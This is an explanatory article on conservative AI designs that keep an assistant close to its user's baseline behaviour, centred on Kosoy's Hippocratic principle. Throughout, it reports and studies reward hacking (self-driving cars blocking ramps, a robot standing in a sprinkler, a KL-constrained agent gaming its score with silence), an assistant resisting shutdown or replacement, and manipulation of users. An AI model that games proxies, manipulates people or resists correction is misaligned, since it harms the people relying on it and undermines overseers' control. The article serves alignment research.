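# Conservative AI Policies That Limit Deviation from Human Baseline Behaviour

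## An assistant that can act for the user or leave the user to act

A conservative AI policy is a rule that keeps an AI system's behaviour close to what a person would have done in its place. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. It responds to the worry that a system searching hard for the best way to reach a stated goal may find a way that no person would have chosen, and that the result may be impossible to undo.

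One such design is an assistant for a single user with a single task. The assistant predicts what the user would do unaided, briefly departs from that in a way she might have chosen anyway, checks whether she then rates her prospects as better, and repeats the process. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched it in March 2021 under the name Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. "Hippocratic" alludes to the physician's rule against doing harm. The assistant must not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than leaving her to act alone. The "timeline" is the user's ongoing forecast of her own success or failure.

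### Why human conduct is the reference

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want from a system, so they give it a proxy, which is something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how this can go wrong in a traffic simulator, where a small number of self-driving cars shared the road with a larger number of simulated human drivers. The real goal was short commutes, and the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block the highway on-ramps. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stood still.

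The simulator scores commute time as a negative number, so a score nearer zero is better. Cars that followed a standard model of human driving scored −2.28 (in thousands), while the cars trained on average speed scored −57.38, about twenty-five times as bad. This kind of failure, called reward hacking, also occurred in the study's other four environments, including a simulation of diabetic patients in which the proxy favoured cheap insulin treatment over the patients' health.

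Average speed was a sensible proxy for normal traffic, because among ordinary drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so nobody had reason to ask how well the proxy would work if they did. Hard optimization led the cars to do this, and the proxy failed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, makes the general point that selecting for a proxy can itself break the link between the proxy and the goal.

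There are two reasons to treat ordinary human conduct as the reference. First, the proxy measure being optimized was a useful guide to the true goal within that range of behaviour. Second, the designer could have relied on people acting as usual, so a system that does worse than they do is not worth using. Laidlaw and colleagues build both reasons into their definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for a proxy does worse on the true goal than the reference behaviour does. Later work still uses the definition, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

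*Embedded Agency* uses a heap of apples to illustrate why the reference protects. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple taken at random is very likely fine, even though nobody has inspected the heap. Someone who searches the whole heap for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test loses that protection, because the rotten one may score highest. The same reasoning applies to the things a competent person might do in the next hour.

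Human conduct leaves room for improvement. In the traffic simulator, cars trained directly on commute time scored −0.93, considerably better than the human-like drivers. People also occasionally do ruinous things, and an assistant that stays close to its user's behaviour stays close to her mistakes too. The design has to achieve some of the possible improvement without making ruinous outcomes so much more frequent that the harm outweighs the benefit.

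### One keyboard and two who can use it

This setting predates the 2021 sketch. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a system that interacts with its environment in rounds. In each round, the system either acts itself or takes a special action, delegation, which lets a human adviser act instead. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the system had taken it, and the system then observes the action and its result.

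It is important that the user and the assistant can take the same actions. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, suggests thinking of a computer keyboard, where the user can press the keys and the assistant can press the same keys through software. This makes it easy to compare what the assistant does with what the user would have done. He warns against picturing a person and a robot cooking together, because they would be moving different kinds of arms at the same time, and it would take extra work to say which of the robot's movements counts as "what the person would have done". The user and the assistant also take turns, and the assistant decides whose turn it is.

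The 2019 paper uses a numerical reward after each round, but the later design has none. The assistant starts out not knowing what the user values, and its only evidence is what she does and what she reports.

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a researcher has a month to write a grant application. She succeeds if the funder accepts it and fails otherwise, and all the work goes through her keyboard.

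A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. For example, a driver might brake at an amber light with probability 80 percent and drive on with probability 20 percent. The *baseline policy* is the policy the user would follow without the assistant's help. Faced with a blank page, the researcher might have a 60 percent chance of opening last year's application, a 35 percent chance of drifting into her e-mail, and a 5 percent chance of seeking advice from a former colleague who once sat on the funding panel. An assistant confined to what she might do has options to choose from only because the baseline includes several possible actions, some of them rare.

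In a *timeline report*, the user states how likely she is to have succeeded, and how likely to have failed, by each future time if she carries on alone from now. In Byrnes's example, she gives the next hour a 0.01 percent chance of success, a 0.01 percent chance of failure and a 99.98 percent chance that she will still be at work. Further entries cover the next eight hours and the next month. Because the report covers her prospects without further help, each one can serve as a fresh point of comparison.

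*Corruption* is any event that makes the report untrustworthy. The assistant might fill the draft with flattering prose until the researcher believes that a weak application is strong, or a program might change her figures before they reach the assistant. In a toy version of the problem from Laidlaw and colleagues, a simulated robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. When optimized for the proxy, the robot neglects the plants. Kosoy's design counts corruption as failure of the task. The grant might still come through after the researcher has been misled, but her reports would no longer be evidence of anything, and the assistant has no other guide.

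A *trap* is a mistake that permanently rules out good performance. For the researcher, it could be submitting a half-finished draft that the funder will not let her withdraw. Kosoy's 2019 definition uses regret, the gap between what a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. Under this definition, a trap is a state after which regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the system does next.

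Kosoy's example has two buttons. Pressing A earns a point every round, while pressing B even once moves the system to a state where it can never earn points again. In a second world, the buttons' effects are swapped. A system that starts without knowing which world it is in can find out only by pressing a button, so no procedure is safe in both. Many standard learning methods rely on trial and error because their designers assume that no mistake is fatal, or that any number of fatal mistakes is acceptable during training. Kosoy points out that such methods end up in every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a video game, which can be restarted, but not in spaceflight or surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real thing.

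Delegation lets the assistant learn from the user without pressing any buttons itself. A person who can do the job already knows enough to avoid button B, even if she could not write that knowledge down, and the assistant can pick up some of it by watching her. The assistant can always delegate, but if it did so every round, it would do neither harm nor good.

### Once through the loop

At first the assistant delegates nearly every step to the researcher. She works on her application much as she would have anyway, and occasionally fills in a timeline report. The assistant records what she does in which circumstances, and how her reports change afterwards.

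From these records, the assistant learns to predict what she would do over the next hour if left alone, with a probability for each course she might take, and what she would report at the end of each such hour. Both are ordinary prediction problems, since the right answer is available an hour later. In time, the assistant may predict her later opinion of an action better than she can. Suppose it finds that her stated chance of success rises by evening when she writes to a knowledgeable colleague, which she rarely does, and falls when she drifts into her e-mail.

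The assistant then departs briefly from the baseline policy, which this section calls a *maneuver*. From its prediction of her conduct, it randomly draws a handful of ways she might spend the hour, and it follows the one after which it expects the most hopeful report. It does not search through everything a keyboard could do. Because the options are drawn at random, this works much like quantilization, which picks randomly from the best-scoring fraction of everything she might do. The chosen option might include writing the letter to the colleague, in which case the assistant writes it. Breaking into the funder's computer might also raise her hopes, but she would practically never do that, so it will practically never be among the options drawn.

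Before acting for the user, the assistant compares doing so with letting her act. It needs to do this because a selection that favours her rare good hours can also favour a rare bad hour that happens to end in a very positive report. The assistant acts only when the likely gain outweighs the added danger, and otherwise leaves the task to her.

When the hour is up, the researcher gives a new timeline report, the *reassessment*. Suppose she put her chance of winning the grant at 30 percent before the maneuver and now puts it at 35 percent. Each figure assumes that she continues alone from that point. The assistant can return control to her, or it can consider departing from what she would do alone for another hour, starting from the new position. Repeated over the month, small steps like this could lead to an application that she might have written by herself only with a long run of luck.

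Byrnes gives two reasons why the assistant does not just do whatever will make the user most hopeful. First, experimenting to find out what makes her hopeful could lead the assistant into a trap, so she does the exploring. Second, her own behaviour can include traps. Suppose she plays a round of Russian roulette during a delegated hour and survives. An assistant that assumed everything she had ever done was safe might sign her up for round after round. The assistant therefore has to consider how often she would do something, as well as whether she might do it at all.

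### Where the design comes from

In a post of a few paragraphs from March 2021, Kosoy stated the do-no-worse requirement formally and then outlined the loop as one way an assistant could meet it and still outperform its user. She left open that better strategies might exist. The post contains no full proof or experiment, and much of the detail is in the discussion beneath it.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose own work starts from the algorithms of the human brain, wrote the fullest plain-language account. He labels it "Confidence level: Low", but he includes Kosoy's replies and corrections alongside his text, so it is a fairly dependable guide to what she meant. He does not endorse her proposal in it, and the second half sets out his doubts, mainly about whether anyone can safely build a predictor as good as the loop requires.

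In the comments there, Kosoy says she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she can make without losing the problem's core difficulty, solves that version, then removes assumptions. One of her earlier designs required the user's most likely action to be the best one. The 2019 design required only that the user sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap. She says the 2021 design assumes even less. It allows a user who may blunder into a trap, such as the roulette player.

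The scheme's assumptions are weaker, but one commenter pointed out that it still needs a user whose estimates of success are well *calibrated*, so that the things she gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Few people would claim to be that well calibrated when forecasting a hard project.

The design's value therefore depends on what it guarantees. We need to know whether the researcher's rise from 30 to 35 percent reflects a better chance of getting the grant or only a better mood, and whether the answer still holds after a hundred maneuvers. We also need to know what must be true of the user, the predictions and the machine for any such guarantee to apply.

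## The requirement to do no worse than the user alone

Kosoy uses the term "Hippocratic principle" for the requirement that an assistant do no worse than the user would alone. The assistant may fail to win the grant, because the researcher might have failed too, but it must not fail more often than she would have without it.

Kosoy gives a short argument for this requirement. Suppose a user has a Hippocratic assistant ready and has to choose between running it and thinking further about better designs. She would do that thinking alone, and the assistant leaves her no worse off than she would be alone, so by her own beliefs, running it is at least as good as waiting. The argument depends on what "no worse" means, and some natural readings would permit conduct that nobody wants.

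### The formula

With the tolerance written as η, Kosoy's condition is:

$$\text{for every } T:\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}^{\text{user}}_{\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}^{\text{assistant}}_{\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\;\le\;\eta$$

- $\upsilon$ is one complete way the world might be, including how the user behaves when left alone, how her surroundings respond and what she values.
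- $\zeta$ is the assistant's prior, meaning the probability it gives to each such world at the outset.
- $T$ is the event at which someone takes stock. Kosoy requires that it happen eventually whatever anyone does, so there is always something to compare.
- $V_\upsilon(T)$ is how good the situation at $T$ is from the user's own point of view in world $\upsilon$. For the researcher, this is her chance of winning the grant as she then sees it.
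- $\mathbb{E}^{\text{user}}_{\upsilon}$ and $\mathbb{E}^{\text{assistant}}_{\upsilon}$ are averages over everything chance might do within that world, first with the user working alone and then with the assistant running.
- $(x)_+$, the positive part, equals $x$ when $x$ is above zero, and zero otherwise.

For each possible world, one calculates how much worse the user is expected to do with the assistant than alone, counting any improvement as zero. The average over all the worlds must not exceed η for any $T$.

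### Why a gain in one world cannot offset a loss in another

Suppose the assistant considers two worlds equally likely, one where the funder likes bold proposals and one where it dislikes them. The researcher alone would have a 30 percent chance of being funded in either world. An assistant that always writes boldly would do much better than her in the first world and much worse in the second.

| World | Chance alone | Chance with assistant | Plain loss | Loss that counts |
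|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder likes boldness | 30% | 60% | −30 points | 0 points |
| Funder dislikes boldness | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average | 30% | 35% | −5 points | 10 points |

This assistant would pass a rule that compared only the averages, since it raises the researcher's chance from 30 to 35 percent. Kosoy's formula leaves out the gain with the funder who likes bold writing, which results in an average loss of 10 points. If η is one point, the assistant fails. To pass, it would have to find out what the funder likes before writing, or let the researcher choose the style.

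The stricter rule matters most when the possible gains and harms differ greatly in size. If values have no upper limit, a plain average could justify a drastic act that does enormous good in one improbable world and harm in all the others. Kosoy's formula gives that good no weight but still counts the harm.

The requirement still involves averaging in two ways. Within a single world, it averages over good and bad luck, so the assistant may accept a small added chance of ruin in exchange for a larger chance of improvement. The whole design relies on this freedom. The formula also averages losses across worlds, weighted by the prior, so it can permit a large loss in improbable worlds. If η is one point, worlds in which the researcher does at least 20 points worse with the assistant than alone can have a combined probability of up to 5 percent. Someone who cares about rare disasters therefore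 has to set η very low.

### Why the comparison must hold at every moment

If the condition applied only at the funder's deadline, an assistant could take the researcher's draft apart on the first day as long as it had a better one ready on the last. If she switched the assistant off on day ten, she would be left with a draft in pieces and less time than before, but a comparison at the deadline would not count this loss. The condition covers every $T$, including the moment she switches the assistant off, so it does count the loss. $T$ can also be set by an event, such as the funder's first message.

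The value at $T$ includes the prospects of unfinished work, so the assistant can take steps whose benefits come later, as long as the user recognizes that those benefits are coming. A commenter on Kosoy's post objected that the assistant apparently has to improve matters by passing only through situations that its user considers good, which excludes routes that look strange or frightening to her but would have worked out in the end. That seems right, and the restriction is necessary for being able to stop at any point.

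Kosoy had already worked on the timing problem in an earlier proposal, *S-dangerousness*. $S$ is any event the assistant can observe. Either the baseline policy or the learning assistant runs until $S$ happens, and then the policy that is best by the user's own beliefs takes over. The assistant's S-dangerousness is the expected value of starting with the baseline minus the expected value of starting with the assistant. If the result is zero or negative, the assistant has done no damage by the time of the handover.

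An assistant can do damage that is easy to miss until a better assistant takes over. Let $S$ be the arrival of a much better assistant on day 20. If the researcher worked alone until then, she would have an unsent draft, with a 30 percent chance of success if she finished it by herself and a 70 percent chance with the new assistant's help. The old assistant would have submitted a passable draft on day 19, with a 40 percent chance of success that nobody could then improve. That is better than the researcher's 30 percent alone, but the old assistant's S-dangerousness is 30 points, the gap between 70 and 40 percent. Kosoy introduced $S$ to account for assistants that do no immediate damage but destroy opportunities a better system would have used.

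The 2021 principle has no such handover, so on this point it protects less than the older definition. It relies on the user's valuation at $T$, and if that valuation is a timeline report, it covers only what she would achieve alone. In that case, the assistant that submitted early passes, with 40 percent against her 30 percent alone. A user who expected better help could include it in her valuation, but a timeline report would leave it out.

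S-dangerousness was also meant for assistants with a poor understanding of their users. Kosoy worried about a system that is powerful enough to do catastrophic damage but not perceptive enough to recognise that it should not. A guarantee of near-optimal performance usually assumes that the system can model its user accurately, and it no longer applies when that assumption fails. A do-no-worse requirement can still be met, because a system without reliable predictions can fall back on the baseline. Kosoy was less sure that an assistant could fully meet the requirement while doing anything useful. The assistant can learn how a user would answer a question, but it can never rule out that a later argument would change her answer.

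### Whose beliefs count

Kosoy describes the principle as a comparison made using the user's beliefs, but $\zeta$ is the assistant's prior. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, drew a distinction that helps explain how both can be true. In *Policy Alignment*, he imagines two helpers that know exactly what a person values. One chooses its actions by using its own beliefs to predict what will serve those values, while the other uses the person's beliefs.

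The two helpers act differently when the AI expects a plan to go very well, the person expects it to go very badly, and there is no time to test who is right. The helper that follows its own beliefs carries out the plan over the person's objections, while the one that follows the person's beliefs does not. Demski prefers the second and calls this approach policy alignment.

A commenter objected that an AI who knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, unaware of what it knows, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that it depends on the owner's view of the AI. She will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases if she thinks the AI is well calibrated about lotteries, but she has no reason to want it to buy any if she thinks it is prone to delusions about them. He agreed that an AI with perfect knowledge and the right values would be fine, but he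 worried that people would have no grounds for trusting it, because an overconfident AI would look the same to them.

Demski also points out that behaviour alone cannot fully separate beliefs from values. A person who ignores flood warnings may think a flood is unlikely, or may not much care what happens if one comes. A helper that tries to replace her beliefs with better ones might therefore replace some of her values by mistake.

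Kosoy's formula uses the two sets of beliefs for different purposes. The user's beliefs determine how good a situation is, since $V$ is her own valuation. The assistant uses its own beliefs to predict which situations its actions are likely to lead to and how she would value them. Demski allows a similar division. His helper needs its own beliefs to estimate what the person believes and wants, so it drops a plan that it knows she would consider terrible. The estimate can still be wrong, and a badly mistaken prior would weaken either scheme.

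An assistant that defers to the user's beliefs can still make some use of knowing more than she does. In Kosoy's example, a chess player who learns that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game has good reason to think it strong, even without understanding why. Similarly, the helper Demski describes may act on the output of a planning program that the user trusts more than herself. But a commenter warned that if the helper can talk her into trusting its plan, it is aligned to something it can manipulate. Kosoy's design treats such manipulation as corruption, and therefore as failure, but this helps only to the extent that the assistant can keep the probability of corruption low.

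### A similar constraint in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards, have studied a requirement similar to the Hippocratic principle for more ordinary reasons. A hospital or online shop whose existing procedure works tolerably well does not want a learning system to perform far worse for months while it experiments. Learning without falling far behind the existing procedure is called conservative exploration.

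Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that at every time $t$, the learner's expected total reward so far is at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline policy would have earned by then. They considered applying the requirement to the rewards actually received, but no learner could guarantee that, because even the best possible policy sometimes has bad luck. Kosoy's formula avoids the same problem by averaging over chance outcomes within each world.

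Because the rule applies to a running total, the learner can build up a margin early and use it later. Suppose the baseline earns one point a day and α is 10 percent. After 100 days of following the baseline, the learner has 100 points and needs only 90. It can then earn nothing for eleven days and still satisfy the rule, since 90 percent of the baseline's 111 points is 99.9. Most methods in this literature follow the baseline early on and then use the accumulated margin to experiment.

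Such a rule is a poor fit for a patient who arrives on one of those eleven days. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the policy used in every episode, such as one attempt by a robot to walk across a room, to have an expected reward above a fixed threshold. The learner can no longer use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset a later shortfall, so the paper's algorithm blends the baseline with a more exploratory policy and gives the baseline more weight when it cannot yet show that the blend is safe. With high probability, the algorithm never violates this requirement. The extra regret does not grow with the number of episodes, but it grows quickly as the permitted shortfall shrinks. Halving the shortfall quadruples this part of the regret bound.

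Kosoy's formula compares the assistant with a user who never had one, so, somewhat like a running total, it lets earlier gains offset later losses. An assistant that had raised the researcher's chance from 30 to 50 percent could later let it fall back to 30 and still comply. Kosoy seems to want a stricter requirement, since she says elsewhere that one should be able to compare leaving the assistant on with turning it off at any given moment. The loop comes closer to this aim than the formula does, because each maneuver starts from a new timeline report.

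The theorems give limited reassurance about traps. Garcelon and colleagues assume an environment in which no policy can get permanently stuck, and Li and colleagues assume that every episode restarts from the same point, but a researcher who has submitted the wrong draft can't start over. Garcelon and colleagues also identify a related difficulty that applies to the assistant: an action that looks safe can lead to a state that the baseline would never have reached and where even the baseline performs badly. For the same reason, an assistant that makes a serious mistake and then returns control to the researcher can still leave the researcher worse off than working alone.

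Recent work brings these methods a little closer to Kosoy's setting. Much of it concerns bandits, which are simplified problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and its choices don't affect which options it has later. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) enforces a baseline constraint using judgments about which of two options is better instead of numerical rewards, and the Hippocratic assistant also has to work from a person's judgments. But the constraint still applies to a running total, and the paper leaves to future work a version in which every pair of options shown to the person meets the standard. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) measures loss against a fixed probability distribution over actions, which resembles a baseline policy, and keeps the expected total loss from growing faster than the logarithm of time. Kosoy's η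 is a stricter limit because it does not grow with time.

The assistant must also estimate how well the user would do alone, and that estimate may be poor. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that a learner can waste much of its freedom to depart from the baseline by allowing for errors in the baseline and the alternative separately. If the researcher does not know how generous the funder is this year, that uncertainty affects her draft and the assistant's in much the same way, so comparing the two should largely cancel it out. Cheng's method estimates the difference between the baseline and the alternative directly, and in experiments it fell back on the baseline much less often.

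### Would such an assistant accept correction?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes an influential definition that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they have broken, and preserves these properties in any new systems it creates. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because a system can fulfil most goals better by continuing to pursue them, which gives it a reason to avoid having its goal changed (Hudson, 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*).

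Kosoy argues that a Hippocratic assistant would be corrigible without further effort. People want corrigibility in case they have made a mistake in building the system, but the same mistake might have ruined its corrigibility, so one has to assume that some part of the system is sound. The Hippocratic principle assumes that the assistant has reliable information about the user's policy and preferences. This information can be incomplete, which may be why the user wants to replace the assistant with an improved version.

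Suppose the user tries to replace the assistant. It could resist only if it were highly confident that resisting would not harm her. Because of the positive part, believing that resistance would be better on average is not enough. Since its information is reliable and the replacement really is an improvement, the assistant cannot become confident that resistance is harmless. In the 2021 loop, it would also need a way to resist that stays close to what the user might have done herself and leads her to give a favourable report. Kosoy considers it quite unlikely that such a strategy exists.

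In a more concrete case from her earlier account of S-dangerousness, a user tries to shut the system down because she believes she should. The system can comply, block the attempt without lasting harm, or do something irreversible to stop her. Irreversible action would score as very dangerous. Blocking her for long would also score badly, because value is lost the whole time. A system with low dangerousness would at most resist harmlessly for a short time and then comply.

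Byrnes was suspicious of arguments like this. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, he writes that corrigibility seems to have been "pulled out of a hat", given how hard it is to obtain in any realistic system he can think of. Kosoy replied by comparing the method to cryptography, where a proof can show that a protocol resists every possible attack without listing the attacks, provided certain mathematical assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the method, but the difficulty now lies in the assumption that an AI system has reliable information about its user. Cryptographers have tested their assumptions for decades, and nobody has done anything comparable for this one.

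Carey and Everitt prove a result in the opposite direction, from corrigible behaviour to doing no harm. They consider a system that a person can shut down, and require three things. The system shuts down when she asks. She asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than shutting it down, given what she knows. And shutting it down never leaves her, on average, below some neutral level. The system therefore continues only when that is at least as good for her as shutdown, given what she knows, so on average she does at least as well as if it had always shut down and does not end up below the neutral level. Carey and Everitt allow that level to be set anywhere, and setting it at what the user would have achieved alone turns the theorem into a do-no-worse guarantee. The guarantee is demanding because the user has to notice every time the system should stop. It also permits manipulation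 that is accompanied by benefits. For example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, noted that the Hippocratic principle resembles his idea of *non-obstruction*. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on does not reduce a person's ability to achieve any of them. In his example, a person without the AI can have either donuts or dogs, whichever she prefers, but the AI gives her pancakes regardless. It helps people who like pancakes best and obstructs everyone else. Turner compares what would actually happen, whereas Kosoy's comparison depends on how the user would value it. Kosoy accepts the resemblance and describes a Hippocratic assistant as non-obstructive at every moment, for all the values and beliefs its user might plausibly have.

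Turner thinks that people want corrigibility mainly because it tends to produce non-obstruction. He imagines an AI that hurts one random person every day but does nothing else, not even resist being switched off. This AI is corrigible but still harmful. Kosoy agrees that corrigibility is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for safety. A system could resist some changes and still always do the right thing, although she would treat resistance as an enormous warning sign. A corrigible system could also do catastrophic harm before anyone noticed and corrected it. She thinks corrigibility offers a margin for error, and its value depends on which errors that margin covers.

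Designers can also aim directly for a system that accepts correction. Hudson's method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected any changes to that goal. Accepting a change therefore doesn't lower the system's score. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, in which the systems accepted shutdown and new goals and still performed well when nobody intervened. Kosoy's argument has no such experimental support. However, a system that accepts correction can still leave its user worse off in the meantime, which the Hippocratic principle is meant to prevent.

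### What the principle does not promise

An assistant that always delegates to the user satisfies the principle, because it does exactly as well as the user alone in every world and at every moment. But such an assistant provides no benefit, so Kosoy uses the principle only as a constraint on an assistant that otherwise tries to do as well as possible by the user's values.

The comparison also counts only what the user cares about. If the researcher would not mind her application damaging a rival's career, the formula leaves out that damage.

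The promise weakens as the baseline gets worse. If the researcher alone would almost certainly miss the deadline, an assistant that almost certainly misses it too still satisfies the requirement. In Turner's extreme example, a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, so an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive. Kosoy suggested that the task for her assistant might be to build a defence against hostile AI, and a user who takes on that task may well have poor prospects alone. Doing no worse than that user would guarantee little, and most of the assistant's value would have to come from how much better it could do.

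## Learning what the user would do

The Hippocratic principle compares the assistant with the user working alone, so the assistant needs a good model of what she would do. It has to build that model without the kind of trial and error that leads into traps. Kosoy's 2019 method, delegative reinforcement learning, has a proof that this is possible.

### When the assistant acts and when it delegates

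The assistant starts with a finite list of hypotheses and does not know which one is true. Each hypothesis covers both how the environment responds to every action and how the user behaves in every situation. Kosoy makes two assumptions about the user, which must hold under every hypothesis on the list:

- She never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every situation, she takes the best long-run action with a probability above some minimum, p.

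The minimum, p, can be low. If the best thing the researcher can do when she faces a blank page is to write to her former colleague, and she does this 5 percent of the time, p could be 4 percent.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each block of rounds, the assistant picks one hypothesis at random, favouring those it currently considers more probable. It works out the best long-run policy if that hypothesis is true.
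2. In each round, it looks at the action this policy recommends. If the user might take that action under every surviving hypothesis, the assistant takes it. If she would never take it under even one of them, the assistant delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses using what happened, including what the user did if it delegated. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a small threshold.
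4. If it drops the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the block on actions that the user might take under all the survivors, and delegates when there are none.

In Kosoy's two-button example, the assistant first delegates to the user because, for each button, there is a hypothesis under which she would never press it. She presses A, which she would not have done if A were the trap. The assistant therefore learns that B is the trap without anyone pressing it, and from then on it presses A itself.

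Dropping improbable hypotheses lets the assistant take calculated risks. Otherwise, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate the same decision indefinitely. But the assistant has a small chance of dropping the true hypothesis, after which it could enter a trap. With N hypotheses, this chance is at most N − 1 times the threshold.

Delegations become rare because each one is informative. Typically, the user takes some action with probability above p under the hypothesis the assistant is following, but never takes it under another surviving hypothesis. Watching her therefore helps the assistant tell which hypothesis is right. Its initial uncertainty is limited, and each delegation removes some of it on average.

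In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes first wrote that the assistant keeps to actions it has seen the human take. Kosoy corrected this to actions the assistant is fairly confident the human *could* take in the current situation. The difference matters for office work, where the same situation rarely recurs. A good hypothesis about the researcher can apply to pages she has not yet written.

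### What the regret bound promises

Kosoy measures regret, the assistant's shortfall from the best possible policy, in expected total reward, and she gives later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. If H is roughly the number of rounds that still carry much weight, and regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then for large enough H:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\; C\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{p}+A\right)(t+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}$$

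Here A is the number of available actions, t measures how much loss a recoverable mistake can cause, and C is a fixed constant. Because H is in the denominator, the average loss per round approaches zero as the horizon grows, which would be impossible if the assistant had fallen into a trap.

The corresponding limit on delegations, which holds with high probability, grows with the fourth root of H. A horizon sixteen times as long therefore halves the limit on average loss and only doubles the limit on delegations. The bounds are more sensitive to other changes. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the regret bound. If the user's best action becomes a hundred times rarer and there are few actions to choose from, the limit on delegations rises about thirtyfold.

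The bound compares the assistant with the best possible policy, so the assistant can perform far better than its user. For example, a user who picks at random among harmless options satisfies both assumptions, but an assistant that always delegated to her would keep earning mediocre rewards. The guarantee covers only finite sets of hypotheses, situations and actions, and the algorithm must be tuned in advance to a chosen horizon.

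### Why one survival proves little

The assumption that the user never enters a trap lets the assistant treat everything she might do as safe. If she survives a round of Russian roulette, as in Byrnes's example, the 2019 assistant has to conclude that the game is harmless, because she would not have played otherwise.

Suppose she plays in one hour out of a hundred, with a one-in-six chance of dying each time. Over ten hours on her own, her risk of death is below 2 percent. If the assistant plays a round in each of those hours, the risk is about 84 percent, even though it only does what she sometimes does herself. Her past conduct is also a misleading guide to the danger, since a fatal round would have ended the record.

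Byrnes points out that the user's own forecasts help limit this danger. If she gives herself a 99 percent chance of getting through the next hour without failing, and she is well calibrated, her ordinary conduct leads to failure at most 1 percent of the time. An assistant that raises the probability of any of her actions by at most some factor raises the probability of failure by at most the same factor.

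Allowing for a user who takes risks makes prediction harder. The 2019 algorithm required predicting whether the user might do something, whereas the 2021 design requires the probability that they will, including for rare acts on which the assistant has the least data. Byrnes notes that the predictions need not be perfect as long as their error has a known limit. That limit is hard to establish for one kind of error.

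### A model of the user is not the user

Developers commonly train language models to earn a reward while penalizing them for straying from a "base" model, which only predicts human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine whether keeping a system close to a model that imitates people also keeps it close to the people themselves. They measure distance by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer watching the system act could expect to gather that the actions came from it rather than from the imitator.

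Training raises the probability that an imitator assigns to what the person does, but it does much less to rule out what the person never does. Suppose the researcher would never submit an unfinished draft, but the imitator has too little data on her to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An assistant that submits an unfinished draft one time in a thousand matches the imitator perfectly, but its KL divergence from the researcher is infinite because she would never do this.

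The paper's main theorem shows that a strong optimizer can exploit such gaps. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will pursue the reward as hard as possible. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer. If it is 20 bits longer, for example, the variant gets about a millionth of the original's weight.

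Past data cannot separate the twin hypotheses, because they have made the same predictions so far. When the event on which they differ occurs, such as the researcher's first working day on a 29 February, the imitator still gives some probability to her becoming a ruthless reward-seeker. An optimizer can adopt that behaviour for a single, modest KL penalty and then continue it with almost no further penalty. More training data rules out only the events that have already happened. In the long run, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

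The idealized imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote the student's lines, and the agent received more reward when those lines sounded more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent could depart from it by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (the nat is a unit of KL divergence).

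With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. The scoring program rated this as neutral, worth half marks, and many silent exchanges fitted into one conversation. The agent spent much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. The silences were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance.

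An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people who produced the model's data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model used as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching better in about 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89 percent with the 20-nat agent.

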